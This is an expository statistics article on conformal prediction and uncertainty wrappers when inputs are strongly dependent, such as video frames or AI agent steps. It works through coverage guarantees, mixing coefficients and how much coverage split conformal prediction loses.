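# Calibrated uncertainty guarantees for models whose successive inputs are strongly dependent

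## What conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers promise, and what they assume

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers and gives the rate at which such sets contain the truth. An uncertainty wrapper is a second model wrapped around a predictive model. It keeps that model's single answer and adds an upper bound on the probability that the answer is wrong. Both treat the underlying model as a black box, so engineers can add them to an existing neural network without retraining it.

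The guarantees rest on assumptions about the data, and the usual ones fail when inputs arrive in sequence. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and a sensor reading resembles the one before it. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results, so its earlier actions produce some of its later inputs.

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published the first versions of conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The original procedure, now called full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate answer, so it is impractical for large models. Most users therefore use a variant from 2002, split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and keeps separate data for calibration.

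### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The procedure starts with a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples not used in training. The user picks a target error rate α, the share of prediction sets that may miss the true answer. An α of 0.1 corresponds to 90% coverage.

1. Choose a nonconformity score: a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For numerical predictions the usual score is the absolute error.
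2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

Suppose a camera system estimates the distance to the car ahead, and we have 19 calibration images with measured true distances. The sorted absolute errors, in metres, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.7. With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 3.2 metres. If the system estimates 40 metres for a new image, the prediction set is the interval from 36.8 to 43.2 metres.

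The "n+1" in the formula matters in small samples. With 20 images, k is 18.9 rounded up to 19, whereas the plain 90th percentile of 20 errors is the 18th. Using the 18th would give coverage of 18/21, or about 86%. With only eight images, k is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the method has to return every possible answer. A useful 90% guarantee therefore needs at least nine calibration examples.

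The score determines the shape and size of the prediction sets. Absolute error gives an interval of the same width for every input. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise makes the interval wider where the data are noisier. For a classifier, a common score is the negative of the probability that the model assigns to a label, and the prediction set contains every label whose probability is above a cut-off. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, regard the choice of score as the most important practical decision in the method. The choice doesn't affect coverage, so a poor score or a poor model still gives 90% coverage, but the sets are too large to be of much use.

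### Why exchangeability is enough

The proof assumes that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool.

The calibration scores are S₁ to Sₙ, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new input's true answer, which is still unknown. The score function was already fixed in training, so if the n+1 examples are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores are also equal, the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among the n+1 scores takes each value from 1 to n+1 with probability 1/(n+1). *Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) equivalently describes the test score as a uniform draw from the n+1 values, once those values are known.

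The prediction set contains the truth exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which means its rank among all n+1 scores is at most k. Coverage therefore has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is rounded up. In the camera example, it is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage probability.

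This argument does not rely on independence, the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. It does require that no earlier decision used the calibration data. Scores on the training data are too small because models overfit. Choosing between two finished models by their error on the calibration set also voids the guarantee, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise.

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which means 90% coverage on average over calibration sets and test inputs together. An engineer has only one calibration set, and coverage with that set may be below 90%.

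### Uncertainty wrappers

A system that has to act on a single answer cannot easily use a set of them. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed the wrapper for such systems, with traffic sign recognition as the example. Developers list quality factors, which are conditions that make an input harder to read, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree splits the inputs by these factors until each leaf holds inputs on which the model errs at a similar rate. The wrapper then counts the model's right and wrong answers in each leaf on a separate calibration set, and uses these counts to compute an upper bound on the leaf's error probability at a confidence level the user requests. At run time, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current input and reports that leaf's bound. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty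 Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) also describes a scope check, which might compare GPS coordinates with the region for which the developers built the model.

One standard bound on a leaf's error rate is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which *COIN* (2025) applies to question-answering models. It is the error rate at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is δ, where δ is one minus the confidence level. For a leaf with m calibration examples and no errors, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/m). *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses a minimum leaf size of 200 examples and a confidence level of 0.999 for traffic signs. At that confidence level, the limit for a leaf of that size with no errors is 3.4%.

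This formula assumes that the 200 examples are independent trials, which is stronger than exchangeability. Suppose they are ten images each of 20 signs, and the model gets each sign either right in all ten images or wrong in all ten. Then there are only 20 independent trials, and the valid bound is 29%.

The same gap can occur outside video. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) calibrated wrappers for a blood cell classifier on about 2.3 million cell measurements from 33 donors. They set the minimum leaf size in measurements, at 200 or 50 depending on the cell type. If the bound should hold for a new donor, the effective sample size is between 33 and 2.3 million, depending on how similar the model's errors are within one blood sample.

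Conformal sets and wrapper bounds serve different purposes and can be combined. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. The wrapper gave more reliable error estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, a combination of both adapted best to the difficulty of the input.

### Dependence, distribution shift and feedback

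Sequential data can violate these assumptions in several ways, which call for different remedies and which people often run together.

Dependence between neighbouring inputs means that earlier inputs help predict later ones. It can be strong even if the distribution is the same at every time step. If glare hides a cyclist in one frame of video from a car, it probably hides the cyclist in the next frame too. An agent debugging a program reads much the same error log at step 13 as at step 12, so if it misread the log at step 12, it will probably misread it again at step 13.

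*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates dependence with daily temperatures, where hot days tend to follow hot days. A forecaster who calibrates during a long mild spell gets small errors and therefore a small threshold. If a heat spike comes just before the test period, the first test days are likely to be hot too, and the intervals miss. Coverage could still be close to 90% when averaged over all the periods in which the forecaster might have calibrated, but that average is of little use to a forecaster who has only the mild period.

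Under distribution shift, the data at one time come from a different distribution than the data at another. This can happen even when neighbouring points don't resemble each other. For example, a detector calibrated on summer footage may later be used in snow. An airline may redesign its website, so that every page a travel-booking agent reads from then on differs from the pages in its calibration runs. In an example from Stocker and colleagues, a forecaster is calibrated on a website's traffic from January to November, a viral video triples the traffic on December 1, and all later forecasts are far too low. Keeping only every hundredth calibration point would weaken the dependence between points but would not correct for the December shift.

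Feedback occurs when the model's outputs change its later inputs. For example, if a drone films a cyclist and steers by its own detections, one false detection can swing the camera towards a tree, and the next frames will show the tree. Similarly, a coding agent might wrongly conclude that a configuration file is corrupt, delete it, and spend the rest of the run reading error messages that the deletion caused.

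Feedback produces dependence, and often shift as well. Old recordings still represent what the system will see when its inputs are merely dependent, but feedback makes those recordings specific to how the system behaved when they were made. For example, if engineers add a rule that the agent must ask a human whenever its prediction set holds more than one answer, the new runs unfold differently from those in the calibration set. Acting on a guarantee can therefore immediately invalidate the calibration data it depends on.

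The same change in the data can be a distribution shift over a short time span and dependence over a long one. An hour of video that crosses dusk shifts from day to night, but in a year of recordings that start at random hours, day and night alternate, so the same dusk is an example of slow dependence. Stocker and colleagues first list GARCH processes, a standard model of stock returns in which calm and volatile days cluster, under dependence. Later they attribute the coverage failure on such data to a change in the marginal distribution of the errors. That explanation does not fit a stationary GARCH process, where only the distribution given the recent past changes and the marginal distribution stays fixed. The distinction matters because they consider shift the real threat and the coverage loss from weak dependence in a stationary series very mild, which does not extend to strongly dependent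 inputs.

### Exchangeable does not mean independent

Video frames in their natural order are not exchangeable, since swapping frame 2 with frame 900 gives a film that no camera would record. But exchangeable sequences can be dependent, and Pólya's urn is a classical example. The urn starts with, say, one red and one blue marble. At each turn someone draws a marble and puts back two of the same colour, so every red draw makes the next red draw more likely. Yet reordering a sequence of draws doesn't change its probability. For example, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

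Independence limits the risk of drawing a calibration set that gives poor coverage, which exchangeability alone does not. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and about 8% of calibration sets give less than 80% coverage. With n = 999, the standard deviation is about one point. This distribution need not hold if the data are only exchangeable. Suppose the 20 scores in the camera example are the numbers 1 to 20 in random order. The 19 calibration scores then determine the last one, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 100%, and it is 90% only when averaged over shuffles.

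Scenes in a video can cause the same problem on a large scale. Suppose the distance estimator is off by the same amount in every frame of a scene, because of the shape of the car ahead or the angle of the sun. An engineer calibrates on 1,000 frames from one scene, and the error is 0.8 metres in all of them. These scores are exchangeable, since reordering identical numbers changes nothing. The threshold is 0.8 metres, and the interval covers the true distance in every further frame of that scene, exceeding the guaranteed 90%.

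The theorem gives no guarantee for a new scene. If scenes are independent draws from one continuous distribution of errors, the error in the next scene is below the error in the first with probability one half, so coverage on new scenes averages 50%. Another million frames of the first scene would not change this, because the calibration set would still contain only one scene, and a 90% guarantee requires at least nine.

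A less obvious version of the mistake is common. A team pools the frames of 50 recordings, shuffles them, and splits them at random into a calibration half and a test half. The random split makes the frames exchangeable, so measured coverage comes out close to 90% however strongly the frames depend on one another. The guarantee holds for frames from those 50 recordings, but it doesn't extend to a new recording, because its frames weren't in the pool.

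## Choosing what to guarantee: one input, a stretch of time or a whole run

A 90% guarantee for video can mean that the intervals cover nine frames in ten on average, or that they cover every frame in nine recordings out of ten. The per-frame rate would determine the share of fully covered recordings if misses were independent, but it doesn't when frames are dependent, so anyone who asks for a guarantee has to say which one they need.

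Suppose the camera system that estimates the distance to the car ahead runs on video. Its intervals miss the true distance in 10% of frames, and the misses come in runs that average 20 frames. A two-state Markov chain describes this behaviour, in which each frame is a hit or a miss and the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. An average run of 20 means that each miss has a probability of 1/20, or 0.05, of being the last in its run. For the share of misses to stay at 10%, hits must turn into misses as often as misses turn into hits. The probability p that a miss follows a hit must therefore satisfy 0.9p = 0.1 × 0.05, so p is about 0.0056.

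### The next input

Standard conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average. In the example it is 90%, and it would still be 90% if the same number of misses were scattered at random. This guarantee suits inputs that arrive one at a time and are largely unrelated, such as the photos a dealer uses to value used cars.

Marginal coverage doesn't specify which inputs the errors fall on. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts each patient's response to a drug with 95% marginal coverage. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough to keep the overall rate at 95%.

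The same thing can happen along a time series. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) considers a model that predicts patients' white blood cell counts at each visit. Cross-sectional coverage is coverage across patients, and longitudinal coverage is coverage for one patient given their history. Intervals can cover 90% of patients at every visit while always missing the same 10%.

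### A month, or the long run

Realized coverage is the fraction of true answers that the sets cover in one window. It varies from window to window, so a guarantee about it must include the probability that a window reaches the promised coverage, for example "in 95% of months, the sets will cover at least 88% of the answers". This form is right for an operator with a monthly error budget, such as one whose staff can correct only a limited number of errors by hand.

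Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) open *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* with electricity demand intervals that have a nominal coverage of 90% but cover only 85% of a test window. They ask whether the shortfall reflects miscalibration or chance, given that forecast errors persist. In the camera example, realized coverage over 1,000 frames has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, so 85% would be unremarkable. If misses were independent, the standard deviation would be just under one point, and 85% would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

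Longer windows help, but only if they contain many runs of misses. Over a month of one million frames, the standard deviation in the example falls to 0.18 points, and clustering hardly matters for the budget. If the runs averaged 20,000 frames instead of 20, perhaps because of fog, the standard deviation would be 5.6 points again. These figures assume that the underlying miss rate is exactly 10%. In practice the threshold comes from a finite calibration set, which adds to the variation, as Zhai and colleagues show.

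Long-run coverage is the fraction covered along one sequence as its length grows. It is attractive because it needs no assumption about the data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves a long-run coverage guarantee for a method that adjusts the error level after each outcome. This guarantee suits a service that runs for years and receives the true answers soon after each prediction, such as daily demand forecasting.

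A long-run coverage guarantee doesn't restrict when the misses occur or how informative the sets are. A method that repeatedly returns every possible answer nine times and then the empty set once has a long-run coverage of exactly 90%. Practical methods can move towards this behaviour. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that if the threshold moves by a fixed step size, the chance of covering the next input keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

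Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how strictly a method can enforce the long-run coverage rate before its individual predictions get worse. An ideal method with exactly a 90% chance of covering each independent input misses about 1,000 inputs in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 30. This fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A rule that allows deviations of about this size can match standard conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. A stricter rule has to push the coverage of individual inputs away from 90% to correct the total. A contract that demands 90% coverage to within ten misses in 10,000 therefore makes the individual predictions worse.

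### The whole run

Whole-run coverage is the probability that the prediction sets contain the truth at every step of a run. An unattended agent task needs a guarantee on this probability because nobody is there to correct a wrong step, and a single one, such as deleting the wrong database, can ruin the result. Forecasters sometimes need this guarantee too. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) aims for one joint region that contains the entire future trajectory, instead of a separate interval for each time point.

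The miss rate per step doesn't determine whole-run coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes the probability that a whole run succeeds as a product of survival factors, each the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. This product is exact under any dependence. For a 100-frame clip in the camera example, the first factor is 0.9 and each of the other 99 is 1 − 0.0056, so the intervals cover the whole clip with probability about 0.52. If misses were independent, every factor would be 0.9 and the probability would be about 0.00003.

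Both systems miss ten frames per clip on average. The system with independent misses has at least one in nearly every clip, while the system with clustered misses has none in about half the clips and averages 21 in the others.

Even 52% is far too low for most unattended tasks. Guaranteeing that 90% of runs have no misses requires calibrating for whole runs, for example on the largest score in each run, as *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) does. This guarantee is still an average over runs, so an agent could fail on every task of one rare type. It also counts a run with one harmless miss the same as a run with fifty misses.

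Nobody can monitor this guarantee while the agent works, because checking it requires the true answers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) therefore separates it from the rule that decides when an agent asks for help. For example, an agent might hand over to a human whenever its prediction set doesn't contain exactly one answer. The share of runs with a handover generally differs from the share with a miss, and an operator needs the handover share to plan staffing.

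### When dependence helps and when it hurts

Clustering raised whole-run coverage in the example because it packed the misses into fewer clips. Li proves a general version of this result for failures that are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence that the Markov chain satisfies. If each step's failure rate is held fixed, association can only lower the probability that at least one step fails, compared with independence, and can only raise the probability that all of them fail. Li illustrates this with two steps that each fail 5% of the time and whose failures have a correlation of about 0.3. The chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to 8.3%, and the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%.

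This result requires more than positive correlation between every pair of steps. Li constructs two cases, both with three steps that each fail half the time and the same slight positive correlation between every pair. At least one step fails in 73% of runs in one case and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. A developer who has measured only pairwise correlations therefore can't tell whether dependence makes a long agent run safer.

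Braking is one of the systems that fail only if every detection over a stretch of time fails. A car approaching an obstacle has many frames in which to detect it, so an isolated miss rarely matters, but many misses in a row can be fatal.

Suppose the misses in our example are missed detections. The probability that a given frame and the next 19 are all misses is 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.038. If misses were independent, it would be 10⁻²⁰. A 100-frame clip contains a streak of at least 20 misses with probability about 0.18. Clustering makes both clean clips and long streaks of misses more likely.

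Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that losing track of an object for a long time may matter more than the average error. In a driving simulator, they used a two-state Markov chain to hide the vehicle ahead from the self-driving software, and varied the share of frames with a detection and the average time spent in each state.

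Safety engineers therefore need a way to relate errors on single frames to sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case in which the hazard depends on a sequence of errors, although the perception component processes single frames. Its formula bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in individual frames. The formula can differ between operating conditions because rain, for example, may change how errors follow one another.

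### The present situation

A driver about to rely on the system wants to know the chance of a miss now, given this image and this recent history. Coverage conditional on the present situation means 90% coverage in every such situation. The camera system is far from meeting this standard. Its coverage averages 90% overall, but its interval covers the next frame with probability 99.4% after a hit and only 5% after a miss.

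If situations vary continuously, so that the same one practically never recurs, no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage for every distribution and still give useful sets. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that works roughly as follows.

Suppose a method with this guarantee has 1,000 independent calibration images. For any image and any distance, say 3 metres, we can imagine a second world that is identical except that, once in a billion draws, exactly this image appears with a car 3 metres ahead. The guarantee must hold for that image in the second world too, so the method's set for it must include 3 metres with probability at least 90%. The chance that the special image turns up among the 1,000 calibration images is at most one in a million, so the calibration data are almost always the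 same in both worlds. The set must therefore include 3 metres with almost the same probability in the first world. Since the argument holds however rare the special image is, that probability must also be at least 90%.

The same argument applies to any distance, so the set must also include 4 metres, or 4 kilometres, with probability at least 90%. The set is therefore infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A method that ignores the data, returns every distance with probability 90% and returns nothing otherwise would be just as informative. The result holds even when the real distribution is smooth, because the guarantee must also cover distributions that aren't. Lin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for coverage given a series' own past.

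The compromise of asking for coverage in every sufficiently large group doesn't help much either. Barber and colleagues show that 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population requires intervals essentially as long as those for 99.5% marginal coverage.

A workable alternative is to fix a limited number of groups in advance, such as day, night and rain, and compute a separate threshold for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives the target coverage within every group if the data are exchangeable. An uncertainty wrapper uses the same idea, with a separate error bound for the set of conditions in each leaf. Each group needs enough calibration data of its own, which for video means enough separate scenes.

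Groups can also be defined by recent outcomes. An electricity forecaster who learns each day's true demand could keep a separate threshold for days that follow a miss. A car usually can't detect in time that its last estimate was wrong, so its inputs can only be grouped by observable conditions, such as the weather or the sharpness of the image. Misses can still cluster within a group, so a braking function needs a limit on consecutive misses as well as coverage for each condition.

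| Decision | Promise to ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing one car from a photo | Marginal coverage | Which kinds of car get the misses |
| Keeping to a monthly error budget | Realized coverage over the month, with a stated probability | When in the month the misses occur |
| Running a forecasting service for years | Long-run coverage | When misses occur, and how large the sets are |
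| Letting an agent work unattended | Whole-run coverage | Which types of task fail, and how badly |
| Braking for an obstacle | Coverage within preset conditions, plus a limit on consecutive misses | Differences between situations within one condition |

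## Using standard conformal prediction unchanged: how much coverage is lost

The simplest way to handle dependent data is to run split conformal prediction as if the scores were exchangeable and accept some loss of marginal coverage. In experiments the loss is often small. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2024) tests this on an autoregressive series, in which each value is λ times the previous value plus fresh normal noise. The models predicted each value from the 11 before it, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage stayed above 89% for every λ up to 0.99, even though at λ = 0.99 the correlation between two values takes about 100 steps to fall to 37%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), coverage fell to 81% at λ = 0.999 and 77% at λ = 0.9999.

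If a predictor used the true λ, its only error would be the noise, so its scores would be independent however large λ was. The coverage loss at λ = 0.999 must therefore come from the fitted model, whose errors partly follow the slow movement of the series. Coverage depends on how strongly the scores depend on each other, and this dependence can be much weaker than the dependence between the data points.

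The earlier version also reports results for minute-by-minute returns of the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 index in 2021. Coverage was slightly below 90% for all three, with a threshold recomputed every minute from the last 500 returns. Part of this shortfall comes from using the plain 90th percentile of the scores without the "n+1" correction, rather than from dependence.

In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) use a simulation to isolate the effect of dependent errors. They give the predictor the true regression function, so its error is exactly the noise. The noise at each step is the sum of the latest t+1 independent normal draws. Two errors share some of these draws if they are at most t steps apart and are otherwise independent. With a 90% target and a million trials per plotted point, coverage was on target for t = 0 and below target for every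 larger t. The loss looked proportional to t/n, where n is the size of the calibration set.

This pattern makes sense because the test error resembles at most the last t calibration errors, and if t is small compared with n, those few errors cannot change the threshold much.

### Two measures of dependence

To turn this pattern into a theorem, we need a measure of how quickly a series forgets its past. The standard one is the mixing coefficient β(τ). Take the series up to some step k, skip τ steps, and take the rest. Then compare the joint distribution of these two pieces with the distribution they would have if the second piece came from an independent copy of the series:

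β(τ) = max over k of d_TV( (Z₁, …, Z_k, Z_{k+τ+1}, …, Z_{n+1}), (Z₁, …, Z_k, Z′_{k+τ+1}, …, Z′_{n+1}) )

Z₁ to Zₙ are the calibration points, Z_{n+1} is the test point, and Z′ is the independent copy. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A series is β-mixing if β(τ) goes to zero as the gap τ grows. Independent data have β(τ) = 0 for every τ, and the moving-average simulation has β(τ) = 0 once τ reaches t.

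For a two-state Markov chain that spends a share π of its time in one state and switches with probabilities p and q, the coefficient for points r steps apart is 2π(1−π)|1−p−q|^r. The hits and misses of the camera system in the previous section form such a chain, with π = 0.1, p = 0.0056 and q = 0.05. Their coefficient is about 0.17 for neighbouring frames and falls by 5.6% with each additional frame of separation.

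Split conformal prediction can keep its coverage even when the mixing coefficient is not small. For example, draws from Pólya's urn stay dependent however far apart they are, because the early colours indicate which colour has become more common in the urn. But the draws are exchangeable, so split conformal prediction loses no coverage. Barber and Pananjady therefore define a switch coefficient, which measures only dependence that would change if the data were reordered.

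The switch coefficient Ψ_{k,τ} is the total variation distance between the distributions of two shortened versions of the same series. The first version deletes a block of τ points, so that the last k points directly follow the early ones. The second takes a stretch from the end of the series and puts the first k points after it. With ten points, k = 3 and τ = 5, the first version is points 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 and the second is points 9, 10, 1, 2, 3. Averaging Ψ_{k,τ} over k from 1 to n+1 gives Ψ̄_τ.

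For exchangeable data the two versions have the same distribution, so the coefficient is zero. For a stationary series (one whose joint distributions don't change over time), Ψ_{k,τ} is at most 2β(τ). The two pieces in each version are at least τ steps apart in the original series, so treating them as independent changes each version's distribution by at most β(τ). Once the pieces are independent, their order doesn't matter, and the two versions have the same distribution.

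### The bound and why it holds

Let L be the number of earlier data points that the predictor reads along with the current input. A camera system that processes each frame separately has L = 0. For a stationary series and a predictor trained on separate data, Barber and Pananjady prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of { (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ) }.

The parameter τ appears only in the bound, so the user does not have to choose it. Every value of τ gives a valid bound, so the smallest bound applies. A larger τ increases the first term and reduces the second. For the moving-average noise, setting τ = t makes the second term zero, so the coverage loss is at most t/(n+1), which agrees with the simulation.

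The proof starts from the fact that a prediction set covers the truth exactly when the test score is at or below the (1−α) quantile of all n+1 scores, including the test score itself. If the scores were exchangeable, swapping the test score with any calibration score S_k would leave their joint distribution unchanged, and the usual argument would follow. In a time series, this swap would separate the test score from the neighbouring scores it resembles.

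Barber and Pananjady delete τ scores before they switch, which barely changes the quantile. For example, if 20 of 1,000 scores are deleted and the 900th smallest is not among them, that score ranks between 880th and 900th among the remaining 980. In general, a deletion followed by a reinsertion shifts the quantile level by at most τ/(n+1).

After deleting the block, the proof replaces the first shortened version of the series, which ends in the test score, with the second, which ends in S_k. This changes the probability of coverage by at most Ψ_{k,τ}. The proof then restores the deleted scores and averages over all k. In any list of numbers, at least a fraction 1−a of the values lie at or below the (1−a) quantile, so the average is at least 1 − α − τ/(n+1). The replacements lower coverage by at most Ψ̄_τ on average, so the total loss is at most τ/(n+1) + Ψ̄_τ. The bound in terms of β follows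 from Ψ_{k,τ} ≤ 2β(τ).

### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose β(τ) = exp(−τ/20) and L = 0. One example, with a slightly smaller β, is a video in which each frame has a 1 in 20 chance of starting a new scene and the system's error is nearly constant within a scene. With α = 0.1, the bound gives the following.

| Calibration frames n | Best τ | τ/(n+1), in points | 2β(τ), in points | Guaranteed coverage |
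|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 45.5 | 20.1 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 92 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 88.4% |
| 100,000 | 184 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 89.8% |

The loss is at most about 1.6 points with 10,000 frames and 11 points with 1,000. With 100 frames the guarantee is useless.

The loss of coverage depends on the ratio of n, the size of the calibration set, to the time scale of the dependence, which is 20 frames here. If scenes lasted 2,000 frames on average, the team would need a million calibration frames to keep the loss to 1.6 points. Stocker and colleagues' view that weak dependence does little harm is fair when the calibration set is 500 times as long as this time scale, but at 50 times the guarantee is already poor.

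A team that knows β can compensate for the loss by targeting higher coverage than it needs. With 10,000 frames, calibrating at α = 0.084 guarantees 90% coverage. With 1,000 frames, the loss could exceed ten points, so no α guarantees 90% coverage unless the prediction set includes every possible answer.

The bound must hold for every series with this β, so the loss on a particular one can be far smaller. For the video with short scenes, a first-order calculation gives a loss of about 7.6/n for the next frame, or 0.8 percentage points with n = 1,000 calibration frames. The bound is 11 points. For a frame from a much later scene, the loss is about 15/n, or 1.5 points. The loss is smaller for the next frame because it often belongs to the same scene as the last calibration frames.

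### How tight the bound is

Barber and Pananjady also show that no bound in terms of β can be much better than theirs. For any coverage loss b that their formula might give, they construct a stationary series on which split conformal prediction loses at least (1−α)/4 times b, which is 22.5% of b at α = 0.1.

The construction randomly chooses between two kinds of series. With probability b/4, the scores increase by one at each step through a very large cycle, so the test score is almost certainly higher than every calibration score and the prediction set misses the true value. Otherwise, the scores are independent and coverage is 90%. For b = 0.2, one series in 20 is of the increasing kind, and average coverage is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%.

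The dependence in this example never fades, since you can tell from the first few scores whether the whole series is climbing. The loss therefore comes from the β term. The example shows that the formula as a whole can't be improved by more than a constant factor, but it doesn't show that a series with quickly fading dependence loses coverage on the order of τ/n.

Dependence can also push coverage above the target, which makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. If no two scores are equal, the excess over 1−α is at most the bound on the shortfall plus a rounding term of less than 1/(n−L+1). In the video example with 10,000 frames, coverage lies between 88.4% and 91.6%.

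An older bound by Oliveira and colleagues shrinks more slowly as n grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Barber and Pananjady summarize it as the minimum over τ of √(τ/n) + 2β(τ). In the video example, it is about 11 percentage points with 10,000 frames and 32 with 1,000. Halving the square-root term takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much for τ/n.

The difference comes from the method of proof. Oliveira and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1−δ_cal, the share of calibration scores below a given threshold lies within ε_cal of the true probability. To prove this, they cut the calibration data into 2m blocks of length a and use every second block. The gaps make these blocks nearly independent, with a correction of 4(m−1)β(a) for the remaining dependence, and a standard inequality for independent data then bounds the error. The proof also requires the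 test point to be nearly independent of the training data, which adds a term equal to β at the distance between the two. The coverage loss is at most the sum of ε_cal, δ_cal and this last term.

Even for independent data, where the true loss is essentially zero, this approach allows for a loss of 2.6 percentage points with n = 10,000 and δ_cal = 0.01. This is because it bounds the deviation for a single calibration set, which shrinks only as 1/√n. Barber and Pananjady bound the average over calibration sets, where sets that give too much coverage partly offset those that give too little.

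The slower bound does, however, hold for every later test point, whereas Barber and Pananjady's theorem applies to the first input after the calibration set. It also extends to realized coverage. With probability at least 1−δ_cal−δ_test, the sets cover at least a share 1−α−ε_cal−ε_test of the points in a test window. Oliveira and colleagues checked this on a two-state Markov chain with added noise, using 15,000 calibration and 15,000 test points. Realized coverage exceeded the bound in all 1,000 simulations at each of several levels of weak to medium dependence.

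### Predictors with memory

Forecasting models usually take recent values as inputs, which breaks exchangeability even if the data are independent. Suppose Y₁, Y₂, … are independent and a model predicts that each value will equal the previous one. The scores are then |Y₂ − Y₁|, |Y₃ − Y₂| and so on. Neighbouring scores share a value, so an unusually large Y₂ makes the first two scores large, but scores further apart have no values in common. Reordering the scores would therefore change their joint distribution.

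The bound above applies to this forecaster, although the classical theorem does not. For independent data, β is zero at every gap, so the coverage loss is at most L/(n−L+1). A model that reads the last 20 values and has 1,000 calibration points then loses at most about two percentage points. In the video example with 10,000 frames, a memory of 20 frames raises the maximum loss from 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

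Memory can also remove dependence. In the autoregressive series, a predictor can make its errors independent by using the previous value. Zhai and colleagues give a case in which an ordinary input is enough. The true answer is a slowly wandering signal plus independent noise, and the input is the signal itself. A predictor that returns its input has independent errors, even though the data are correlated over very long times. For this reason, Barber and Pananjady state their main theorem with the switch coefficient of the scores. The version with the β of the data is simpler but can greatly overstate the loss of coverage.

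### A gap between training and calibration data

So far we have assumed that the predictor was trained on separate data. If a team instead trains on the first part of a recording and calibrates on the rest, the first calibration frames closely resemble the last training frames. Because the model has already fitted those training frames, its errors just after the boundary tend to be too small, which lowers the threshold.

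The remedy is to discard the first τ* calibration scores, with τ* large enough that the remaining scores depend little on the training data. Keeping the first τ* scores does limited damage. In the worst case they all lie below the threshold, so removing them would leave the same number of scores above it in a slightly shorter list. The share of misses then rises from α to α(n+1)/(n+1−τ*), where n now counts only the calibration points.

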